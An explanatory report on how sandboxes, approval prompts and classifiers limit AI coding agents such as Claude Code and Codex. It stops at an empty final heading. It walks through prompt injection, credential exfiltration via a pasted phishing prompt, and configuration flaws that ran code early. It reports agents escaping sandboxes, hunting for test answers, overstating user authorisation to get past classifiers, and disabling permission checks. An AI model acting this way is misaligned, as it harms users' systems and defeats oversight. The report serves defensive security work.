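# Security of sandboxed AI coding agents: permissions, credentials and the code that leaves the sandbox

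## What a coding agent can reach and how sandboxes limit it

An AI coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, write code and run commands in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Developers use them to build features, fix bugs and run tests, often on the laptop that holds their access keys and private projects. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code inside it can reach. Browsers and cloud providers have long used sandboxes to run untrusted code. A coding agent's commands come from a model whose output nobody can fully predict, and which may have just read text that an attacker wrote.

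Earlier coding tools carried less of this risk because they only proposed text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tools into six levels, from autocomplete (L0) to agents that start maintenance work on their own (L5), and identifies the steps to L3 and L4 as changes in security. At L3 the tool begins to run commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At L4 the developer no longer approves individual steps and reviews only the finished result, so a flaw may reach shared systems before the review. The levels describe ways of working, and one product can operate at several of them.

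### The loop, and whose permissions it uses

In *What is agentic engineering?*, the software developer Simon Willison settles on the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, and an ordinary program called the harness does the rest, as Willison's *How coding agents work* and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) both explain. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as web search and a terminal. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to run the project's tests. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing between rounds. The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call, by which time it may have made hundreds of calls. Unless the harness has condensed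 the conversation, a sentence that the agent read in a file at the start of the job is still part of its input at the end.

The tool that matters most for security is the one that runs terminal commands. The operating system runs each command as a process under the account of whoever started the agent. Its core, the kernel, checks each attempt to open a file against that account's permissions, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the command. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that agents run command-line tools "with the same permissions and entitlements as the user". The process also receives a copy of the harness's environment variables, the named settings in which developers often keep keys, unless the harness removes them first.

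Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term ambient authority for access that a program has because of where it runs. To test how readily an agent uses such access, Goel built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of several situations, without any defences. The agent accessed secrets in its environment variables in all ten runs, followed instructions planted in a project file in nine of ten, and used the terminal where simple file tools would have been enough in four of ten. The results show that this behaviour doesn't require a software bug, because the operating system permitted every command. They don't give a failure rate for today's products, since Goel ran one minimal agent only ten times per situation, on a model that newer ones have since replaced.

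### A failing test on a developer's laptop

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a terminal and asks it to fix a failing test. The job requires changes only in the project folder, called the workspace. The rest of the laptop, called the host, holds an API key for the language model, a GitHub token, credentials for the company's cloud account, and a browser logged in to email and several internal systems.

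Without a sandbox, the agent can read every file that the developer's account can read, including the workspace, all other projects on the disk, the terminal command history, the folders where command-line programs store their logins, and the browser's data folder. It can change most of these files, including the settings that the terminal loads whenever it opens. It can also contact any address on the internet, other machines on the office network, and services on the laptop itself, such as a test database. It can't open other users' files or system files that need an administrator's password, but these include almost nothing the developer cares about. Security engineers call the most damage an agent could do with its access its blast radius, and here that is roughly everything the developer could do at the same keyboard.

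Much of that damage runs through credentials, meaning any secret that proves identity to a service. They differ a good deal in what they give their holder:

- **A model API key** identifies an account with a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Its holder can run up charges on the account and, depending on the provider, reach files stored there.
- **A GitHub token** gives access to code on GitHub, the hosting service where many teams keep their projects. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, work out how far one reaches. A "classic" token with the broad repository permission covers every repository its owner can access. Through GitHub's own connector for agents it opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can write.
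- **Cloud credentials** let their holder give orders to a provider such as Amazon Web Services. Depending on the role behind them, that might mean reading one storage folder or deleting a production database.
- **An SSH key** is a file that logs its holder in to remote servers, and many developers also use one to upload code.
- **A session cookie** is a token that a browser keeps after login. It lets its holder act as the logged-in user, usually without a password or second factor, because the service treats the login as already done.

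GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to reading a single repository, for example. Parkinson and colleagues use almost the same example to show why people seldom use such restricted tokens. A read-only token is enough to summarise a project's open issues, but the next task is to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A broad token saves the developer from repeated interruptions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) lists credentials "broader or longer-lived than the task requires" among six recurring patterns of excess authority in coding agents.

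Credentials are also easy to find. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems before outsiders do, spent six months assessing agents. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the team found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, terminal history and environment variables. An agent can even use a credential without reading it. If the developer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line program, any command the agent runs through that program uses the developer's login.

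### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks to agents by origin: the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users are more likely to do harm on their own laptops through carelessness than through malice. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the user, and model-level defences are largely meant to catch requests that depart from what the user wants.

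A model can also overstep its task without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a job, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In the company's experience, stronger models make fewer blunders but find more ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. On the laptop, the test might fail because a database refuses the connection, and the agent might find the production password in a neighbouring folder and try that. In the most serious public case so far, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), the agent exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of its sandbox and onto the internet.

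Outside attackers mostly use prompt injection. They plant instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes this weakness to the way models receive the user's request, file contents and tool output as one sequence of tokens, without being able to tell reliably which parts carry authority. Software projects make the problem worse because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions. Jha and colleagues point out that a filter has to judge whether a line such as an installation step is information or an attack, which can be hard in a code repository.

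Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that in a public test of prompt injection, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, rising to 5 to 6% when the attacker had a hundred tries and could adapt each one. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who installs public packages, because a package's publisher can revise it as often as they like.

A planted instruction can lead to exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, when an agent meets the three conditions that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. An agent working on the failing test meets all three. It has access to the source code and the keys. It takes in untrusted content as soon as it reads an error report that quotes a third-party library or opens a web page to look up the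 error. It also has a network connection because it may have to download a package. Willison advises users to avoid the combination. He has little faith in products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do other harm without meeting all its conditions. An agent that reads a malicious file and can delete things could ruin a project without an outside connection. A later guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, therefore widens the last condition to include any ability to change state. Parkinson and colleagues build this rule into their design. They also note that what an agent reads stays in its context as the loop continues, so revoking its access later does not undo the exposure. Their design treats a session that has accessed sensitive data as exposed until someone discards the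 context.

A boundary around the process works the same way whether a command comes from a phished developer, an overeager model or malicious instructions in a web page. If the cloud credentials are not inside the sandbox, the command cannot send them anywhere.

### Isolation technologies, from lightest to heaviest

Every program accesses files, devices and the network by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and how much of the host that kernel can access.

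**Process sandboxes** are the lightest kind. The program runs on the host, and the host's kernel blocks certain requests from it and from every process it starts. The main reason to enforce limits in the kernel is that they also apply to these child processes. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA notes that once the command launches another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a written policy to a process. Linux has several mechanisms, which products combine. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system, which contains only chosen folders. Landlock lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself to listed paths and, in newer versions, listed TCP ports. Seccomp filters system calls by type and can block those that an ordinary build never needs.

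Each of the Linux tools covers only part of what a sandbox must restrict, so they need to be combined. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Landlock to restrict file paths and ports, and seccomp to restrict dangerous system calls that Landlock does not govern. Its seccomp supervisor, a helper program that approves calls one at a time, does not make decisions about file names, because the kernel rereads the name from the program's memory after approval and another part of the program could have changed it in between. Landlock's port rules also cannot filter by internet domain, so a policy such as "only the package registry" needs another component to check destinations.

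**Containers**, of which Docker's are the best known, give a program its own file system, process list and network interface. The laptop's home folder is absent unless the developer mounts it (makes it available inside the container). The host's kernel enforces this separation and handles every system call, so a kernel flaw that code in the container can trigger may give that code access to the whole machine. Linux containers cannot run on the macOS kernel, so on Macs, Docker Desktop and similar products run them inside a Linux virtual machine, whose kernel the containers share.

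**gVisor** puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, which leaves far less of the host's kernel exposed. Anthropic uses it for the code that its claude.ai chat service runs on company servers. According to Wang and Zheng, gVisor makes system calls slower and causes trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of Linux behaviour. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but rates its guarantees as potentially weaker than those of full virtualisation.

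**Virtual machines** have their own kernel. A hypervisor, with help from the processor, divides the physical machine, and code inside a virtual machine would have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host, even after taking over its own kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to a minimal kernel and a few simulated devices so that it starts quickly. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. The virtual machine and the host share the hardware, the hypervisor and anything the user connects. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, automatically mounts the folder the agent starts from, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent can read, edit or destroy anything in that folder.

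| Technology | What enforces the boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up time, from Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host kernel | Kernel, installed programs, permitted files | About 30 ms (bubblewrap) |
| Container | Host kernel | Kernel, mounted folders | About 300 ms (Docker) |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as a program on the host's | A small part of the host kernel, mounted folders | About 200 ms |
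| MicroVM | Hypervisor and processor | Hardware, hypervisor, mounted folders | About 100 ms (Firecracker) |

A heavier sandbox is not necessarily slower to start, as the last column shows, though a microVM needs memory for its own kernel and access to the processor's virtualisation features. It is not necessarily safer in a given case either. Prasakis holds that containers isolate less well than microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against them, because the answer depends on the attack. NVIDIA's red team lists limits on network traffic, writes outside the workspace and changes to configuration files as mandatory, and a separate kernel only as recommended. Those priorities seem right for the laptop, because a virtual machine with the home folder mounted and an open internet connection would expose the cloud credentials even if nobody attacked a kernel.

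Many developers run agents without a sandbox. Of 68 agent users whom Prasakis surveyed, 26 used a sandbox and 35 never had. He recruited them informally through his own network and university, and a third worked in security, so the share of all developers who use a sandbox may well be lower.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because an agent can use whichever is left open to get around the restriction on the other.

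If a sandbox confines changes to the workspace but leaves the network open, the agent cannot damage the rest of the laptop. But if the file limits cover only writing, the agent can still read the user's SSH key and send it anywhere. Blocking reads outside the workspace protects the key, but the agent can still send out the project's source code and any token saved in a project settings file.

If a sandbox blocks the network but does not restrict file access, the agent cannot send data out directly, but it can alter a file that another program will later run or obey, such as the settings a terminal loads when it opens. The next time the developer opens a terminal, the altered instructions run outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions and unrestricted network access. Configuration files inside the workspace pose the same problem, so NVIDIA wants them closed to the agent even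 though the rest of the folder is open.

With both limits in place, the agent can read and change the project, apart from those protected files, and can contact only what the job requires. Egress control means rules on outgoing traffic. For coding agents, it usually takes the form of a domain allowlist, which names the internet domains the sandbox may contact and blocks all others. In Anthropic's design, the sandbox has no direct connection. Its traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which checks each domain and asks the user about new ones. The file limits stop the agent from bypassing the proxy by planting something that would run on the host.

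A credential that the agent needs for its work is harder to protect, because the agent has to be able to use it from inside the sandbox. In some of NVIDIA's tests, the network controls held, but the testers still got the secrets by persuading the agents to print them in the chat. This risk matters most for agents that many people can talk to, since on a personal laptop the chat goes to the developer. But any channel out of the sandbox could leak a key stored inside it, so some products use a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the real key to approved requests.

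These limits apply only to processes that start inside the sandbox, and some of an agent's tools start outside it. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers the terminal tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, run outside the sandbox and must provide their own safeguards. If the developer with the failing test has added a GitHub connector this way, a program on the laptop that the sandbox does not restrict holds the GitHub token, and the agent can call that program whenever the model requests it.

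## Claude Code: from approval prompts to an operating-system sandbox

Since launching Claude Code, Anthropic has tried three ways of stopping commands the developer would not want. At first the developer had to approve each risky step. In October 2025 the company added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It later added auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) approves or refuses them. All three are still in the product, and the settings on each laptop determine which apply.

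### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic exempted a few safe commands, such as those that only print text. This design relied on the user to review the agent's actions, which is more reasonable here than in most software because developers can usually read a terminal command and tell what it will delete.

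Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts, but that rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. An agent fixing a failing test mostly asks to run the tests, edit a source file and run the tests again, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of these requests. If 93% of requests are harmless, a user with perfect attention will approve 93%. How often users approve harmful requests is a better measure of whether they are paying attention.

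In newer data from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. So they do turn down some requests, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

The same article describes a direct test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. That decline is the best evidence for fatigue in Anthropic's data. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because five in six testers approved the command even near the start. The testers were working in a test environment with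 no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful.

Many developers avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. The rule often covered a language interpreter such as Python, which amounts to approving almost anything, since the agent can write any program and run it through the interpreter. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

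Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to catch an agent rewriting the wrong module, but it is much less useful against a single command that uploads a file, because the command may finish before anyone has read it.

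### What the sandbox enforces

The sandbox was meant to make most prompts unnecessary. If the operating system guarantees that a command can't change files outside the workspace or contact an unknown server, the user has less to judge. In Anthropic's internal use, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

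According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sandboxed command can write to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It cannot write to some files inside the workspace, including Claude Code's settings files and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

The proxy on the host enforces a domain allowlist that starts out empty, so at first Claude Code asks the user about every domain. The proxy also refuses most names that resolve only to the laptop itself. By default it doesn't decrypt traffic, so it controls where a connection goes but can't inspect the data sent over it.

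The default limits on reading are much looser. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. The default settings restrict where a command can send cloud credentials but don't stop it from reading them. Developers can list files and environment variables to withhold from sandboxed commands. They can also have the sandbox show commands a placeholder instead of a secret, and the proxy then inserts the real secret in requests to approved hosts. Another setting blocks reads of the user's files outside the working folders.

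The sandbox also covers only part of what Claude Code does:

| What runs | Inside the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands and the processes they start | Yes | The operating system |
| Built-in tools that read and edit files or fetch web pages | No | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Tool servers on the laptop, connected through the Model Context Protocol | No | Permission rules for each call; the server itself has the user's full access |
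| Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as startup | No | Nothing beyond the user's own account permissions |
| Commands that the user has exempted, or that Claude retries outside the sandbox | No | Approval by the user, a standing rule or the classifier, depending on the mode |

A sandbox rule that hides a file from terminal commands doesn't hide it from Claude's own file-reading tool, and the sandbox's domain allowlist doesn't apply to the tool that fetches web pages (second row). To apply the same limits to these tools, a developer has to write them again as permission rules.

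The last row exists because some programs don't work in a sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. In manual mode the user gets a prompt, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in the mode that skips prompts the retry runs without a check. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves its retry outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns retries off. According to Anthropic, the underlying weakness is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a tired user's approval or a persuasive injected instruction can let a command run unsandboxed.

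The sandbox is off by default. A developer can turn it on with one command, but if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs without the sandbox unless another setting makes it exit. The sandbox is not available on native Windows. Companies can require the sandbox for all their developers through centrally managed settings.

Even when switched on, the sandbox confines only terminal commands, which is not enough for unattended work. For that, Anthropic advises users to run the entire program inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, so that the file tools, tool servers and hooks are confined too. Claude Code on the web runs this way on Anthropic's servers, with a proxy that keeps the GitHub token outside the sandbox.

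### Auto mode

A sandbox may need reconfiguring for each new tool or service, and some jobs need access to the host that breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode is for developers who would otherwise turn the prompts off. The company had reason to worry about developers working without prompts. In one incident it had logged, Claude deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and in another it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

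In the design Anthropic describes there, read-only tools and edits inside the project run without a check. Terminal commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the disk go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool output because planted instructions usually arrive there. Claude Code also disables any standing rule broad enough to approve arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

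The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second runs only if the first flags an action, and it reasons through the same material before making the final decision. If the second stage also blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A separate probe scans tool output before Claude reads it and attaches a warning to anything that resembles an injected instruction.

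Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The full process blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 benign commands and 10 overreaching ones. At those rates, the expected result is:

| | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
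| 1,000 benign commands | 996 | 4 |
| 10 overreaching commands | 1.7 | 8.3 |

The developer would see about twelve blocks, a third of them mistaken. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, so the inconvenience is small. The 1.7 commands that get through are a bigger worry, because one of them might delete a production database. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is about five in six. The first stage alone would miss fewer, about 0.7 of the ten, but it would also block 85 benign commands. Anthropic added the second stage to avoid that.

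The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

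Later results are somewhat better. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. About 110 therefore got past both, so adding those testers as a second check would have stopped very few more. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

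Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for was found in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because the data come from everyday use, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic or firms working with it, but the gap in the controlled study is so large that auto mode is very probably better than approving prompts out of habit. That does not mean it is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

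The supervised model can also work against the check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together these were fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases support the decision to keep Claude's explanations away from the classifier.

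Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except where users had already set a different default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in then. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the same plans. A developer on a Pro plan who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings therefore gets the classifier without the sandbox. When the two run together, Claude names the domains each command needs, and the classifier's approval allows access to them for that command only.

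### How well Claude resists prompt injection

Before any classifier has to act, the model may ignore a planted instruction. On an earlier benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. According to TechFeed, Claude models had nearly saturated that benchmark, and a new one has replaced it. Anthropic built the new test with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface, and draws on 1,130 attacks that work across many situations.

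On the new test, attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports 15-attempt rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 system card, reports success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 on a separate coding test that allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario.

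Later models have matched or improved on this. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its September *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Haiku 5.5, the budget model, has also become much better at resisting injection, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026).

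The lowest attack success rates come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's models was only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the test could reveal little about what auto mode added. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's automatic reviewer and in 19.03% with full access. The testers had optimised their attacks against Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results, so an attacker who can study the current product has better chances. They also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension.

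Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays Johann Rehberger's claim that his attack on auto mode works 80% of the time. Willison considers Rehberger among the most credible researchers in the field. The claim is compatible with a benchmark success rate of 0.2% or even zero, because that rate is an average over a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who finds one good method can use it repeatedly. Such a low rate is good evidence that crude injections now fail, but poor evidence about whether a determined attacker would.

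### Code that ran before the trust prompt

Some attacks never involve the model. When developers open an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

In the most direct case, Claude Code processed a project's settings during startup, before asking whether the user trusted the project. Those settings come with the code, so the project's author could use them to define a hook that runs a command. A developer who opened a stranger's project only to review a proposed change could have run the stranger's command before answering the trust prompt. In the other two flaws, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had decided to trust it.

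A model that resisted injection perfectly would not have helped, because no model chose the command. Today's terminal sandbox would not have helped either, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before it interprets or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

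Even with the fix, a developer who trusts a project enough to work on it may not want its author to choose the security settings. Claude Code now ignores project settings that would switch off the sandbox's file limits or authorise the proxy to send out a real credential. Some of these restrictions are recent. According to Anthropic's documentation, before version 2.1.285 a project could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled them.

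### The February 2026 exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs after a trusted user, an employee, pasted in the harmful instruction. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked. It doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails or how well other prompts would work.

Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that don't match the user's request, such as uploading files when the user asked for a bug fix. In this case there was no mismatch, because the user's own message told the agent to read the credentials and send them away. An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee the email had already deceived. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

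Newer models have not closed this gap. Opus 5.5 is better than its predecessor at resisting instructions in web pages and tool output but worse at resisting text that users paste in, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). A more useful change came in auto mode, where by August 2026 Anthropic had placed exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The user's intent therefore no longer affects the decision, but a model still has to recognise that an upload is exfiltration. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts.

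Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment work in such a case. It names two: egress controls, which would block the upload regardless of the reason for it, and a file boundary, which would keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

By default, the sandbox does not fully enforce either limit. Commands can read the credential files, and when one tries to contact an unknown domain in manual mode, the proxy leaves the decision to the user, who in this case believes the request is legitimate. For the sandbox to stop such a pasted prompt, the developer has to turn on the strict allowlist, which blocks unlisted domains without asking the user, and list the credential files that commands may not read. The developer must also set both limits in the permission rules for the built-in tools. It is simpler to run all of Claude Code in a container that holds no credentials, with a firewall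 that blocks unapproved destinations. There would then be no credentials for the pasted prompt to send, but any legitimate task that needs the cloud account would also fail until the developer found a safer way to grant access.

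## OpenAI Codex: separate settings for access and approval

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs commands on a developer's machine in an operating-system sandbox without network access. Claude Code users have to turn these limits on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides the controls into two layers. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Developers can therefore turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox.

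### The two settings together

Codex has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can read files but needs approval to change them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. Full access removes the file and network limits.

The approval policy is usually either "on-request", under which Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it, or "never". A "granular" policy keeps some kinds of prompt and automatically rejects requests of other kinds. Until August 2026, OpenAI also offered an "untrusted" policy, which asked before any command not on a list of known safe ones. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, found that Codex refuses to start a session if the policy is still set to "untrusted".

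For the developer with the failing test, the main combinations work out like this:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does about the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On-request | Reads the code, and asks before editing it or running the test |
| Read-only | Never | Reads the code and reports what seems wrong |
| Workspace-write | On-request | Edits the code and reruns the test, and asks before downloading a package or changing files elsewhere |
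| Workspace-write | Never | Edits and reruns, but has to manage without the download |
| Full access | Never | Anything the developer's account can do, without asking |

With the approval policy set to "never", the developer sees no prompts in either workspace-write or full access mode, but the agent can do much more damage with full access. Suppose again that the test fails because a database refuses the connection, and the agent finds the production password in a neighbouring folder. In workspace-write mode, it can read the password but can't connect to the database, while with full access it can do both.

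Full access with on-request approval protects very little. Crosley points out that Codex requests approval when a command needs to leave the sandbox or use the network, and full access removes both triggers. Some prompts remain, such as those from rules the developer has written for particular commands.

The access and approval settings are independent, but any approved command can run outside the sandbox with the developer's own permissions. A standing rule that allows a type of command lets those commands run this way without a prompt.

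### What the defaults leave open

Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request approval for folders under version control, where a tool such as Git records every saved change. It recommends read-only for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo. The workspace includes the current folder and the system's temporary folders.

In a writable workspace, the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders and everything in them stay read-only. `.git` holds the project's history and the scripts that Git runs automatically, and `.codex` holds the project's settings for Codex. Claude Code's sandbox protects similar files from the agent. In Codex, saving a commit needs approval because it writes to `.git`. The read-only protection covers only those three folders. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises developers to treat changes to build steps and package-manager scripts as sensitive too, because other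 programs may run them later without the sandbox.

Reading is much less restricted. By default, Codex can read files "almost anywhere", according to the OpenAI engineer Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. On the laptop, that includes the cloud credentials and the SSH key. OpenAI's permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026, are named sets of file and network rules that can also deny reads. Developers should test a rule that denies reads before relying on it, because Duke University staff found in April that Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of its configuration, according to the university's *Introduction and Control Model*. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, which makes the test easy.

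With the network off, a command that reads the cloud credentials has no direct way to send them out. Web search is a separate tool, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the agent with newly planted instructions, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

The risk rises sharply when a developer turns on the network, perhaps because the test needs a package. Unless they also enable Codex's network proxy or set domain rules, commands get unrestricted internet access while keeping their wide read access. The proxy starts with an empty domain allowlist and blocks local and private addresses. Safely allowing one package registry therefore takes two settings, and a developer in a hurry may only turn on the network.

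### Secrets in the cloud version

Codex can also run a task in a container on OpenAI's servers, where it has no access to the laptop. Each task starts with a setup phase, in which a script installs the project's dependencies from the internet. In the agent phase that follows, the model works without internet access unless the developer has allowed it for that environment. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*.

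According to OpenAI's documentation, secrets are available only during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent phase starts. Codex can therefore use a token to fetch packages from a private registry and remove the token before the model reads any files. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, and the agent can read them (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environments*). A developer who enters the same token as a variable instead of a secret exposes it to the agent.

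Removing the secret prevents a later prompt injection from finding it, but two gaps remain. First, if the setup script copies the token into a settings file, that copy could still be there when the agent starts. Codex also caches prepared containers, and in Business and Enterprise workspaces everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. Second, a malicious package's installation script could run during setup with access to both the secrets and the network, even if no model makes a mistake.

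The design also doesn't suit work in which the agent needs a key throughout, such as testing code that calls a paid service. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user objects that environment variables expose the key, that a setup script that copies the secret into the environment does the same with more effort, and that a separate key manager adds complexity. For agents that companies run through its API, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, its term for a credential proxy.

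### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

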